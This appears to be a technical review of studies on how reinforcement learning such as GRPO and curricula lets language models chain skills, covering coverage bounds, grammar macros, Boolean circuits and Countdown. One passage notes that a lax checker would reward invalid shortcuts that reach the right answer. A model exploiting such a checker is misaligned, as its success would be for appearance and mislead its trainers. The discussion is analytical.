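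Reinforcement learning on the atomic skills barely improved accuracy on new sequences, while training on 12,800 composite questions more than doubled it. Before reinforcement learning, the model's first mistake came on average 18.5% of the way through the solution, usually when it had to use the prompt. Afterwards, the first mistake came 71.8% of the way through, and 70% of the remaining mistakes were failures to recall a memorised fact, which is an atomic skill.

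The researchers claim that the atomic skills must come first, based on comparisons with other kinds of preparation. Models that had learned only one of the two skills gained much less. So did models fine-tuned on a small number of composites, even though they began with about the same score on composites as the model that knew both skills. This result is a problem for any simple version of the view that the starting success rate predicts what reinforcement learning will do.

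They also measured pass@k with up to 512 attempts. The model prepared on atomic skills kept a clear lead over its starting model. When the preparation used composites instead, the starting model caught up by about 32 attempts. The researchers interpret the lasting gap in the first case as evidence that the starting model lacked the new strategy altogether, but 512 attempts cannot establish that.

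Learning the atomic skills first is less strictly necessary than the conclusion suggests. When the researchers repeated the comparison with Llama-3.2-1B, reinforcement learning raised the model prepared only on composites from 41% to 72% on new sequences, while the model prepared on atomic skills reached 59%. With Qwen, the two kinds of preparation gave nearly the same results on new sequences across three runs. Learning the atomic skills first was consistently better only on unfamiliar relations, where the scores were 49% against 32% with Qwen and 37% against 17% with Llama.

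That advantage may come specifically from the skill of reading facts from the prompt. After fine-tuning on questions about the prompt, accuracy on questions of the same kind with unfamiliar relations was 70%, compared with 4% when both training and testing involved recalling memorised facts. A model that had learned to read from the prompt could therefore already handle many relations it had never practised, and reinforcement learning could build on this.

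The model could learn to combine the two skills without reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on both atomic skills and composites gave 62.90% on new sequences, slightly more than the 60.85% from fine-tuning on atomic skills followed by reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement on new sequences therefore seems to come from practising composites, whether the model imitates worked solutions or is rewarded for its own. On unfamiliar relations, however, reinforcement learning was ahead by about 8 points.

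## How training can reach combinations the model never produces at the start

Practising combinations of skills helps a model learn through reinforcement learning only if some attempts earn reward, and at the start of training the model may never succeed on a long chain of skills. Training can still teach it these chains in two ways.

In staged amplification, the model trains on problems it sometimes solves. As it improves, it occasionally solves slightly harder problems, and these successes provide the rewards for the next stage. The model eventually earns rewards on chains of every length, but it earns none at a given length until it can sample correct answers there.

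In generalisation, the model trains on short combinations, learns a rule for combining steps, and then applies it to longer combinations on which it has never earned reward. In the string-function experiment, for example, training on pairs of functions improved accuracy on chains of three to five.

Staged amplification requires a supply of intermediate problems, while generalisation requires the long task to follow the same rule as the short one. A training run can use both routes.

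### The ten-step task in stages

In the ten-step task, each right choice has a probability of 0.1, so direct training needs about 10^10 rollouts per success.

Now suppose that a checker can also score shorter chains. The model first trains on the first choice alone, then on the first two, and so on, and it moves on whenever the newest choice has become 99% reliable. At the start of stage k, it makes k − 1 learned choices followed by a new one, so it succeeds with probability

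0.99^(k−1) × 0.1

This success rate is 0.1 at the first stage and about 0.091 at the tenth, or one success in 11 rollouts. At every stage, more than half of all groups of eight rollouts would contain a success, so GRPO would have something to learn from. Getting one success at each of the ten stages would take about 105 rollouts in total. Learning a step takes more than one success, but even if each step took 1,000, the whole curriculum would need at most about 105,000 rollouts, because successes become more frequent as the step improves. At the end, the full chain would succeed about 90% of the time.

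The learned steps don't have to be quite so reliable for this to work, although the cost rises quickly when they are not:

| Reliability of each learned step | Rollouts per success when the tenth step is new | Success on the full chain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 11 | 90% |
| 90% | 26 | 35% |
| 70% | 248 | 2.8% |
| 50% | 5,120 | 0.1% |

Each stage can be pure reweighting, because training only increases the frequency of outputs the model already samples. Yet after ten stages, the model regularly produces a chain that would not have appeared in any feasible number of samples at the start.

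The arithmetic assumes that someone knows the answers to the shorter chains, that the model does not forget earlier steps while it learns later ones, and that training on short chains leaves the next choice as likely as it was before. The last assumption can fail, and may have failed when fine-tuning on single string functions taught Llama to explain one function and stop. If training on nine-step chains taught the model to stop after nine steps 99% of the time, the tenth stage would begin with one success in about 1,100 rollouts instead of one in 11.

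If the checker rewards only the full chain, training has no stages, because correct early choices earn no reward on their own. Even if the model always made the first choice correctly, its success rate would rise only from 10^-10 to 10^-9, and it would still almost never earn a reward that could preserve the improvement.

### When one rule covers every step

The calculation above treats the ten choices as separate skills. Suppose instead that the model uses a single skill for all of them, such as finding the latest intermediate result and feeding it into the next step. Improving that skill enough to double the probability of each correct choice, from 0.1 to 0.2, would multiply the chain's success rate by 2^10, or 1,024, whereas doubling the probability of only one choice would double it. If training on two-step chains raised the probability of each correct choice to 0.9, the model would complete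 the ten-step chain 35% of the time, even if it had never been rewarded for completing one.

Progress can also be sudden when every step relies on the same skill. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple classifier that makes T yes-or-no decisions in a row and learns only when all of them are right. If each decision is right with probability P, a fraction P^T of attempts leads to an update. When the classifier is guessing, that is one attempt in 1,024 for ten decisions. The same weights make every decision, so each update makes the next one more likely. Accuracy stays almost flat for a long time and then climbs quickly. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand shortened the flat phase, and Patel and colleagues saw the same effect with OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model, on GSM8K.

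The GSM8K curriculum of Motwani and colleagues allows a rough check on which route a real model takes, because they tested each stage on chains longer than any it had trained on. The table compares each stage with the starting model:

| Longest chain in training so far | Accuracy at that length | Accuracy at the next length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.06% to 56.22% (×1.6) | 20.07% to 28.57% (×1.4) |
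| 3 | 20.07% to 37.76% (×1.9) | 6.70% to 15.55% (×2.3) |
| 4 | 6.70% to 18.23% (×2.7) | 3.57% to 9.23% (×2.6) |

A chain of four problems begins with a chain of three, so if the fourth problem stayed exactly as hard as before, accuracy on chains of four should rise by the same factor as accuracy on chains of three. The two factors in each row are fairly close. Most of the gain at the next length therefore seems to come from more rollouts reaching the last problem without a mistake, which is what staged amplification requires. The model shows little sign of having improved at the extra step itself before practising it, except perhaps at length four.

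Accuracy also rose from under 1% to between 2% and 4% on chains of six to eight problems, which were never in training, but the starting figures are too close to zero for the same comparison. The string experiment is better evidence for a general rule, because training on pairs stopped the model from ignoring the combination in three-function problems.

### Why the cost of search depends on coverage

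In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) study how much a learner must sample to find good answers in the first place. They count the answers it has to sample from the model separately from those it has to get scored.

Their measure of coverage compares the starting model with the best model under a KL penalty, which is the ideal reweighting from earlier. The coverage coefficient is

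C = the largest value of best(y|x) / old(y|x)

over all prompts x and answers y. It is roughly the number of answers one would have to sample before finding a good one by chance. Foster and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, an algorithm that has to find its answers by sampling can need as many as

min{C, exp(Rmax/β)}

samples, where Rmax is the highest possible reward and β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. In the ten-step task with β = 0.01, the ideal model almost always succeeds, so C is about 10^10. The other term is e^100, so the bound is about 10^10. With β = 0.05, the bound falls to about 4.6 × 10^8, but only because the ideal model itself would then succeed just 4.6% of the time.

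A learner can need few scores even when coverage is poor. Foster and colleagues discuss an existing method, XPO, that deliberately explores unfamiliar answers and needs a number of scores that doesn't depend on coverage. But nobody knows whether the optimisation XPO requires can be done efficiently. Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few scores and runs in time polynomial in C. Better exploration can therefore reduce the number of answers that need checking, but it cannot avoid the computation needed to find good answers when the model almost never writes one.

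A learner can do better if it explores one step at a time. Under extra assumptions, Foster and colleagues replace the coverage of whole answers with the coverage of single tokens. In the ten-step task, that would reduce the coefficient from 10^10 to about 10. They assume that the learner can return to a partial answer and try different continuations, and that the value of a partial answer is a linear function of known features. Their analysis is also limited to a simple class of models, comparable to a language model in which only the last layer is trained.

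### What a curriculum costs

Motwani and colleagues prove that a curriculum can reduce the amount of training needed from exponential to polynomial. Their theorem uses the model of chains introduced earlier, in which step j succeeds with probability q_j = p × σ_j. At the start of training, every q_j lies between two fixed limits, one above 0 and the other below 1. Each σ_j has its own parameters, so training on chains too short to include step j cannot change it. The learning rule is a plain policy gradient that subtracts the average reward, which is close to GRPO.

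The proof depends on the signal-to-noise ratio of an update, which is the squared size of the update's average divided by its variance. When this ratio is small, the update is mostly random. For rare successes, one can estimate the ratio in three steps.

1. A successful rollout pushes the parameters of a given step by some amount v. The other rollouts earn nothing and push them by almost nothing.
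2. If a share s of rollouts succeeds, the average push over N rollouts has mean s × v and variance of about s × v² / N.
3. The ratio is therefore about (s × v)² / (s × v² / N) = N × s.

At a success rate of s, a useful update takes on the order of 1/s rollouts. If the model trains only at the full length H, s shrinks exponentially as H grows, so the number of rollouts needed grows exponentially.

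Removing the noise would not solve the problem. The guaranteed improvement from a noise-free update is proportional to the square of the gradient, and the gradient for one step is scaled by the product of the other steps' success probabilities. In the ten-step task, that product is 10^-9, and its square is 10^-18. In the last stage of the curriculum, the corresponding figure is about 0.83.

The curriculum in the theorem moves on when the newest step reaches a reliability of 1 − ε. For the full chain of H steps to succeed with probability at least c, (1 − ε)^H must be at least c, so ε can be at most about −ln(c)/H. For ten steps and a target of 90%, ε is about 0.01, which gives the 99% reliability used in the worked example.

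Success is no longer rare in such a curriculum. Training needs the most rollouts at the end of a stage, when almost every rollout succeeds, because a group without a failure gives GRPO no learning signal. Seeing a failure takes about 1/ε rollouts, which grows in proportion to H. The total number of rollouts is polynomial in H, as long as the gradients of the individual steps don't shrink too quickly near the target.

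The same analysis implies that training on a random mixture of lengths takes about H times as long as the curriculum, because only about one update in H is at the length the model is currently learning. It also implies that if a learner trains on full-length chains but is rewarded for every correct step, the number of rollouts per update grows with H just as it does in the curriculum. Short problems with outcome rewards can therefore replace step-by-step grading, which is usually much harder to obtain.

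Because every depth has its own parameters, the theorem excludes generalisation by assumption and describes only staged amplification.

*Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) states the condition more generally. A curriculum saves samples if all its stages together need fewer samples than learning the final task directly. If direct training needs C^L samples and each of L stages needs C, the curriculum reduces the number of samples by a factor of C^L / (L × C). For the ten-step task, C and L are both 10, so the factor is 100 million.

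They show that this situation arises when reasoning is a path through a tree and the model gives about equal probability to each of d options at every branch. In one example, the model must determine whether a secret set of positions in a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, and it picks the positions one at a time. The probability of making n correct choices and then correctly deciding to stop is about 1/d^(n+1). Each further choice makes success only d times rarer, so a stage that adds one choice still needs a manageable number of attempts.

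Bu and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with either of two curricula reaches high accuracy with a polynomial number of samples. A depth-increasing curriculum gradually lengthens the chain, as in the worked example. A hint-decreasing curriculum gives the model most of a correct solution, then gradually takes it away. In the ten-step task, the model would first make only the tenth choice, then the ninth and tenth, and so on. This curriculum requires a correct solution to each training problem, but no shorter problems.

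The number of rollouts the curriculum needs depends heavily on the assumption that all ten choices are equally probable. The total is the sum of the rollouts needed at each stage, so one very unlikely step can account for nearly all of it. Suppose that one of the ten choices had a probability of one in a million instead of one in ten. Direct training would need about 10^15 rollouts per success. The curriculum would need only about a million per success at that step, because training in stages keeps the small probabilities from multiplying. That could still be too many, since the curriculum can't reinforce a step until the model takes it.

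### From short blocks to full-length chains

A model may be able to complete several steps at a time. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, show how to use this ability so that the amount of training needed depends on the model's coverage of short blocks of steps rather than of the whole chain.

Rajaraman and colleagues study the task of simulating a semiautomaton, a machine that updates its state by the same rule after every input symbol, such as one that keeps a running total modulo 11. The full chain has T steps, and the starting model can complete any block of B steps with a reasonable probability, 1/C. Getting all T/B blocks right in one attempt can then take as many as C^(T/B) rollouts. They note that no algorithm can improve on this for problems with no structure.

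Their algorithm exploits the fact that every block is itself a valid short problem:

1. **Guess and check.** It samples attempts at the first block until the checker confirms a final state. It starts the second block from that state and continues in this way to the end of the chain.
2. **Train on blocks.** It now knows where each block begins and ends, so it can run ordinary reinforcement learning on blocks alone until the model is moderately accurate.
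3. **Boost.** It trains more models, each concentrating on blocks that the earlier ones got wrong, and lets them vote.
4. **Compose.** It runs the voting models on one block after another, passing each final state to the next block. A last round of boosting on complete chains raises the accuracy further.

Boosting is necessary because the chance of failure can add up across blocks. A chain of 100 blocks fails at most a quarter of the time if each block fails at most once in 400 attempts. Voting can achieve this rate, and the number of models it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of blocks.

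Failures to learn from become difficult to find as the models improve. If the current models fail on one block in a chain of 100, picking a block at random finds the failure 1% of the time. The algorithm therefore tests every block in a chain and then chooses among those it flagged. This changes the mix of training examples somewhat, and much of the proof shows that the change does little harm.

The part of the number of checks that depends on coverage is proportional to (T/B) × C + C, if we ignore logarithmic factors and assume that the model never reaches the right final state by accident. In the ten-step task, this expression equals 110 for blocks of one step, 600 for blocks of two, 300,000 for blocks of five and 2 × 10^10 for a single block of ten. Rajaraman and colleagues call the effect coverage expansion, because the trained model has good coverage at a length where the starting model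 had almost none.

The method needs a checker that can confirm the state at the end of every block, because the guess-and-check step would be impossible with a checker for only the last state of the chain. The starting model must also have adequate coverage on every possible block, from every starting state.

The program, not the model, joins the blocks, and the final system is a group of voting models run in a loop. The theorem therefore shows that competence on short blocks can be enough to solve a long task, but not that a language model would learn to chain the blocks by itself, which is the ability the string experiment examined.

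### How mixed difficulties can order themselves

Developers often train on a mixture of easy and hard problems without arranging them in stages. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) show that with a suitable mixture, a model can still learn the easier problems before the harder ones, which they call an implicit curriculum.

The analysis uses a one-layer transformer that has to apply L operations to a starting state in the right order. A frozen part of the network already performs single operations almost perfectly. Training changes only the attention layer, which has to learn which operation in the prompt to look up at each step. At first, it gives all the operations equal weight.

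On short chains, the model can learn from an outcome reward alone. Beyond a certain length, the model does no better than guessing, and the gradient is exponentially small in the chain length L. Supervised fine-tuning still works at such lengths because it gives feedback on every step.

For a mixture of lengths, the central result concerns the margin Δ, the probability of the correct next state minus that of an unrelated wrong one. The learning signal from chains of length L is roughly proportional to

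Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

The first factor is small when the model rarely gets through the whole chain, and the second is small when little remains to learn. These are the values for three lengths, if Δ is the same for all of them:

| Margin Δ | Length 5 | Length 15 | Length 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | 10^-14 |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 |

Early in training, almost all the signal comes from the shortest chains. Because all lengths use the same attention layer, learning the short chains also raises Δ on the long ones. By the time the model has little left to learn from the short chains, the long ones contribute almost as much signal. In the actual model, Δ is lower for longer chains because attention has more operations to choose from, so the long chains start contributing signal later than the table would lead you to expect.

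This works better when the gaps between chain lengths are small. If each length is a small multiple of the one before, chains of the next length start to give a useful signal while the model is still improving on the current length, and progress is fairly steady. Huang and colleagues call this the relay regime. If the gap is large, the model must master the shorter chains almost completely before the longer ones give any useful signal. Training on the shorter chains still sharpens the attention layer, but very slowly, so accuracy on the longer chains stays near zero for a long time and then jumps.

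A small experiment with addition modulo 96 gave the expected result. When the training mixture contained chains of 5, 15 and 45 steps, the model improved on each length in turn. When it contained only chains of 5 and 35 steps, accuracy on the 35-step chains stayed near zero throughout.

Huang and colleagues then trained two Qwen models with GRPO to multiply whole numbers, using the number of digits as the measure of difficulty. The smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 steps when trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers. When trained only on five-digit numbers, it scored zero for all 1,000 steps. When the training mixture had small gaps between lengths, accuracy rose on successively longer multiplications, eventually including the longest in training. With large gaps, accuracy on the second-shortest length improved only after a long plateau,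 and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero.

The smaller model's hardest problems had nine digits in both mixtures. Nine-digit problems made up about a third of the mixture with large gaps and only a seventh of the other, so the failure wasn't due to a lack of practice at that length. The comparison is less direct for the larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, because its hardest problems had ten digits in one mixture and eighteen in the other.

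When trained on a single length of four, five or six digits, the larger model also improved on lengths up to nine, although accuracy dropped sharply beyond lengths close to the one in training. This limited generalisation may drive the relay, because a model that has learned one length can then sample correct answers at the next.

However, accuracy on chains fell when Motwani and colleagues trained on a random mixture of GSM8K chains, even though the mixture contained every length from one to five and so had no large gaps. Each of their training steps used a single prompt, so every update came from only one length, whereas Huang and colleagues mixed lengths within each batch. Updating on one length at a time may have made the GSM8K run less stable, but nobody has tested this explanation.

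### How real tasks differ from these models

The coverage-expansion theorem assumes a Markovian semiautomaton, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the next input. A language model, however, can look back at everything it has written, including earlier mistakes. Rajaraman and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out ordinary transformers. They relax it by letting a state represent a whole block of tokens, which would cover a model that looks back over a fixed distance.

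The steps in that theorem and in the analysis by Huang and colleagues are also deterministic, with one correct result each. In the theorem of Motwani and colleagues, the model gets no reward after any mistake. But real models sometimes notice an error and go back, as Llama once did in the string experiment, and many problems have several valid solutions. In both cases, the probability of success is higher than the product of the step probabilities along a single flawless path, so direct training may be more likely to succeed than the formulas imply.

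In most of this work, harder problems are simply longer ones. Huang and colleagues note that problems may instead be hard because they need rarer atomic skills, or planning and search, and their theory doesn't cover these cases. A smooth range of lengths wouldn't help with a skill that none of the shorter problems use.

The hardest requirement to meet is probably knowing how to break a problem into steps. Motwani and colleagues could reward chains of every length because they had built the chains themselves and knew each intermediate answer. For a difficult mathematical problem, finding useful intermediate results may be most of the work, and there may be no shorter version with an answer that a program can check. A large collection of ordinary problems could still, by chance, include easier ones that prepare a model for the harder ones, but only if both use the same steps.

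## Does reinforcement learning build new procedures or make existing ones reliable?

A model can get better at long chains by carrying out the same steps more reliably or by using a different method. Both raise accuracy, so final answers alone don't show which one happened. Several recent studies therefore compare the steps models write before and after training.

### A task where a program can check every step

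Abdulsalam and colleagues built a task with an alphabet of 20 letters and a fixed set of rules, which they call a grammar. Each rule lets the model replace one letter with a particular string of two to six letters. For example, three of the rules turn `a` into `qs`, `q` into `nd` and `s` into `iq`. Replacing a letter with a string is called an expansion, and the reverse is called a contraction.

A problem consists of a string and a target letter, and the model has to contract the string until only the target remains. For example, expanding `a` gives `qs`, then `nds`, then `ndiq`. The model sees only `ndiq` and the target `a`, and can solve the problem with three contractions: `ndiq` → `qiq` → `qs` → `a`.

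Abdulsalam and colleagues first pretrained a small transformer, about a hundredth the size of Qwen3-4B, on random chains of expansions and contractions. Each step applied a single rule, and the chains had no target, so the model learned the rules without seeing solutions to problems. They then trained it using GRPO with an outcome reward. The checker tested whether an answer ended with the target and whether each step started from the string the previous step had produced. It did not test whether the rules allowed each step, so answers with invalid steps could also earn reward.

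A separate program sorted the contractions the model wrote into four types:

| Type | What the step does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | Applies one rule | `ndiq` → `qiq` |
| Macro | Merges contractions that build on each other | `qiq` → `a` |
| Parallel | Merges contractions that don't depend on each other | `ndiq` → `qs` |
| Spurious | Makes a change the rules don't justify | `ndiq` → `nqq` |

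The pretraining data demonstrated only primitive steps. If a trained model uses macros regularly, it is doing something that no example taught it directly.

### From single steps to macros

A problem's difficulty depended on how a solution that applies one rule at a time compared with the limit of 256 tokens per answer. This solution fits within the limit in the easiest of five groups and exceeds it by more steps in each harder group.

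The starting model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained model solved some of them within 16 attempts. Each group contained only 16 problems, so the exact success rates are uncertain. But the starting model failed all of its nearly 33,000 attempts, so its average success rate on these problems was probably below about 1 in 11,000.

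Training first made primitive contractions more reliable. The model then began to merge them into macros and parallel steps, and macros overtook primitive steps at about iteration 12,500. After that, the model kept reusing a fairly stable set of merged steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues compare this to chunking, as when chess players learn to see a group of pieces as a single unit. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a loosely similar order in ordinary language models, which first became more confident in routine steps and then varied their high-level plans more.

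The checker would also have accepted a solution that went from the original string to the target letter in a single step. This shortcut would have been a valid macro, since every problem starts from an expansion of its target. But a model that had found the shortcut could have solved problems of every length at once, so the gradual spread of smaller macros suggests that this model did not find it.

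### Why GRPO drops invalid shortcuts that RFT copies

Abdulsalam and colleagues ran rejection fine-tuning (RFT) with the same prompts, group size and KL penalty as GRPO. RFT improved quickly at first and then levelled off, much as it fell behind on string functions. The RFT model tried many shortcuts, but many were spurious, whereas the GRPO model's shortcuts were increasingly valid.

To explain the difference, they work out how GRPO treats any feature of a rollout, such as a particular invalid step. Suppose that n of the G rollouts in a group succeed, and that the feature appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Adding up the advantages of all the rollouts that contain the feature gives

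√((G − n)/n) × k⁺ − √(n/(G − n)) × k⁻ = √(n(G − n)) × [k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)]

The square root on the right is always positive, so the sign depends on the bracket, which is the share of successes with the feature minus the share of failures with it. GRPO makes a feature more common only if it appears more often in successes than in failures.

In a group of four rollouts with two successes, if an invalid step appears in one success and both failures, the sum is 2 × (1/2 − 1) = −1, so GRPO discourages the step. If a valid macro appears in both successes and one failure, the sum is +1, so GRPO encourages it. RFT learns to imitate both the invalid step and the valid macro.

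The formula leaves out clipping, the KL penalty and differences in length between rollouts. It also implies that GRPO would reinforce an invalid shortcut that reliably led to the right answer, because the shortcut would be more common in successful rollouts. GRPO favours valid steps here only because invalid ones usually leave the model with a string it can't reduce to the target.

Kong and colleagues derive a related result for unlimited samples. If a step appears in a share p of rollouts, and rollouts with it succeed more often than rollouts without it by an amount Δ, then its share among successful rollouts exceeds p by

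p × (1 − p) × Δ / (overall success rate)

When p is very small, its first increases are very small too, which may be one reason macros took thousands of iterations to become common.

A separate comparison supports GRPO's advantage but not this explanation of it. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on problems in which the model must filter and transform a range of whole numbers and then, for example, count or add up what is left. GRPO and RFT used the same prompts and answer checker. Chaudhry chose the RFT settings from 27 trial runs and did not tune GRPO, yet GRPO scored 8 to 11 percentage points higher.

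In Chaudhry's experiment, RFT initially took all its samples from the starting model. When Chaudhry instead drew new samples from the improving model in three rounds, RFT recovered about 30% of the gap on one set of prompts. In the grammar experiment, RFT always sampled from the current model, so outdated samples can't explain the plateau there.

Some of GRPO's lead over RFT may also come from practising hard problems more, rather than from penalising failures. About a third of the prompts in Chaudhry's mixed set were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers that RFT learned from. Most of GRPO's improvement was on hard problems. Chaudhry also cites studies in which fine-tuning on filtered samples came close to GRPO when the samples were refreshed at every step.

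GRPO didn't help Chaudhry's model solve a wider range of problems. With 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the starting model solved 98% and the GRPO models about 96%. GRPO can make a model more reliable by being more selective than RFT, without producing anything like a macro.

### What pretraining has to supply

Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied the pretraining data to find out what macros develop from. They changed ρ, the weight of a contraction relative to an expansion when the program that generated the chains chose a random step. If a string allows three expansions and one contraction, for example, the chance of choosing the contraction is 1/4 at ρ = 1 and 4/7 at ρ = 4.

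A higher ρ makes contractions more common, but it also makes one contraction more likely to follow another. Reinforcement learning never reliably produced macros or parallel steps at low ρ, but they appeared earlier and in greater numbers at higher ρ.

A control run used data with about as many contractions as the data for ρ = 2, but fewer in a row. The resulting model behaved like the one for ρ = 1. So the model needed practice at several contractions in succession, and simply seeing more contractions was not enough.

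This result partly supports both sides of the debate. The macros weren't in the pretraining data, but they emerged only when the model already tended to write the sequences that macros compress.

### Merging steps in a larger model

In the grammar, a macro always involves the same letters, so the model could have memorised a list of useful replacements. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which Qwen3-4B had to simplify Boolean circuits. A circuit is a list of assignments that combine true-or-false values using operations such as AND, OR and XOR (true when exactly one of its two inputs is true).

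Suppose g1 = B XOR B and g2 = A XOR g1. XOR is true only when its inputs differ, so g1 is always false and g2 equals A. A solution in primitive steps simplifies g1 first and then g2. A macro reduces A XOR (B XOR B) to A in one step.

The researchers replaced the operation names with meaningless tokens and taught the model what each one did by fine-tuning. The fine-tuning examples simplified one assignment at a time and contained none of the macros the researchers later analysed. They then trained the model with GRPO, limiting each answer to 128 tokens. Variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model could not succeed by memorising particular strings.

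The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 test circuits when a primitive solution fit within the limit. When it didn't fit, the model rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with only 16 attempts per circuit, the model solved 27 of 40 circuits whose primitive solutions were one step over the limit, 20 of 40 at two steps over, 6 of 40 at three, and 4 of 40 at four. Every step in those solutions was valid, and each solution contained at least one macro.

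The macros also worked beyond the cases the model had needed during training:

| Macro | Needed during reinforcement learning | Correct uses in test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

In the first three macros, the part in brackets always has the same value, so the model can drop it. The model seems to have learned this as a general operation and applied it to OR, which training did not require.

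The last macro works for a different reason. It is a standard law of Boolean algebra, which Qwen almost certainly saw in pretraining, yet the model never used it. If reinforcement learning had only given the model access to what it already knew about Boolean algebra, we would expect at least a few correct uses. The lack of any suggests that training taught it something narrower, although the meaningless tokens may have made the law hard to recognise.

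### Too difficult or just too long?

In both experiments, the hard problems were those where a solution in primitive steps could not fit within the token limit, so repeated attempts at such a solution could not succeed. The starting model may therefore have failed because it ran out of tokens, even if it could do the simplification. Its score of 39 out of 40 on shorter circuits makes this quite likely. Abdulsalam and colleagues could have tested this simply by giving the model more tokens, but they did not.

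So the starting model might have been able to simplify the same circuits in more steps. This weakens the contrast between 1,024 attempts and 16, which mostly measures how rarely the starting model wrote short solutions.

The macros are still evidence of a change in procedure. To write one, the model has to work out the combined effect of several steps without writing down the intermediate results. The starting model hardly ever did this, but the trained model did it correctly with unfamiliar variable names. Making primitive steps more reliable would not have been enough, because no sequence of primitive steps fit within the limit.

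The individual macros may still have begun as rare steps that training made common, since GRPO could reinforce a macro only after the model had sampled it. A problem one step over the limit needs only a little merging, so the difficulty levels could have acted as a curriculum. In that case, reweighting explains how each macro spread, and the solutions that combine several macros are new.

The length limit was also the reason to merge steps. Without a tight limit, an outcome reward gives a model little incentive to be brief. GRPO made Chaudhry's models write longer answers, and a similar experiment on grammar or circuits with a generous limit might produce few macros.

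### Longer expressions and new kinds of expression

In the string-function experiment, combining more functions also meant writing a longer solution. A model that improves on such problems may have learned to write longer solutions (length generalisation) or to combine familiar parts in new ways (compositional generalisation). In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Simon Park, Simran Kaur and Sanjeev Arora tested the two separately, using the arithmetic game Countdown.

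They drew each expression as a tree in which every operation joins two smaller parts. Expressions with the same operations in the same arrangement share a pattern. For example, 12/3 + 5 and 40/8 + 2 both have the pattern A/B + C. There are 18 patterns with three numbers and 96 with four.

Qwen2.5 models were trained on puzzles with three or four numbers and tested on puzzles with more. The 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from almost zero to 39% with five numbers and 18% with six.

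To test compositional generalisation, they left out A/B + C, along with 14 larger patterns that contain it or turn into it once the model has worked out one of the parts. They then sampled 1,024 answers to every test puzzle before and after training. The table shows how often the models used some of these patterns correctly in puzzles that called for them, and how often they used them anywhere in the test:

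| Held-out pattern | Correct uses where needed, before | Correct uses where needed, after | All uses, before | All uses, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/B + C | 127 | 5,631 | 1,335 | 5,705 |
| A × B + C/D | 32 | 6,570 | 919 | 9,728 |
| (A − B)/C + D | 107 | 269 | 11,018 | 6,358 |
| A/(B/C + D) | 0 | 438 | 19 | 3,918 |
| All 15 held-out patterns | 513 | 30,934 | 28,733 | 88,698 |

The starting model could already write all 15 patterns, but fewer than 2% of its uses were both correct and in a puzzle that needed the pattern. After training, this share rose to 35%. Total uses tripled, but uses that were both correct and needed rose sixtyfold, so the model became much better at recognising when to use the patterns.

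This resembles strategy selection in modular arithmetic, except that here the improvement extended to patterns the training puzzles were meant to exclude. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) similarly describes reasoning models as learning heuristics for using mechanisms their starting models already have.

The starting models' uses of these patterns look more like guesses than a weak version of the same skill. Park and colleagues found that these models tended to try one expression after another until they reached the length limit. So it is misleading to say training merely brought out an existing ability to solve these puzzles, even though the starting models already used every pattern.

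The trained model may have received a slight signal about the held-out patterns, although Park and colleagues say it received none. Many Countdown puzzles have more than one solution, so the model could sometimes have earned a reward for using a held-out pattern on a puzzle built from another. But a broader test gave a similar result. Models trained on a random half of the patterns still produced more than 95% of all the patterns and solved nearly 70% of four-number puzzles on average.

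### When the harder part comes last

The structure of an expression affected how hard it was to learn, even with the same number of operations. Balanced trees were the easiest, and right-heavy trees, which have most of their operations in the right-hand part, were often the hardest. In A/(B/C + D), for example, the model has to write the first number and the division sign before working out the longer part that follows.

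For division with four numbers, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model had a precision (a measure of how often it used a pattern correctly) of 88% on balanced patterns, 77% on left-heavy ones and 61% on right-heavy ones. The larger models had smaller gaps. At its best checkpoint, the 7-billion-parameter model did better on right-heavy subtraction (86%) than on left-heavy subtraction (84%).

Park and colleagues attribute the difficulty to planning ahead. To test this, they asked the model to write the operation before both of its parts, as in `div(add(1, 2), 3)`, so that it had to plan ahead for both sides. The gap between left-heavy and right-heavy patterns mostly disappeared.

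The smallest model learned right-heavy four-number patterns first when it was trained by supervised fine-tuning instead. This was only one run, but the result makes sense because fine-tuning supplies correct examples of every pattern, whereas in reinforcement learning, patterns that are hard for the model to begin correctly earn fewer rewards.

Leaving out the hard patterns, right-heavy subtraction and division, did not help the smallest model. In all three attempts, it learned only to collect the small reward for correct formatting. It could get past this stage with the full range of patterns and larger groups at the start of training.

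Park and colleagues also looked for the same effect in Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model that writes proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. They considered proofs that begin by splitting the problem into two parts, such as the two directions of an "if and only if" statement, and compared the number of steps in each part. The figures are percentages:

| Proofs | Balanced | Left-heavy | Right-heavy |
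|---|---|---|---|
| In the fine-tuning data | 51 | 14 | 35 |
| Written by the trained model, problems from the same data | 56 | 16 | 29 |
| Written by the trained model, other problems | 68 | 19 | 13 |

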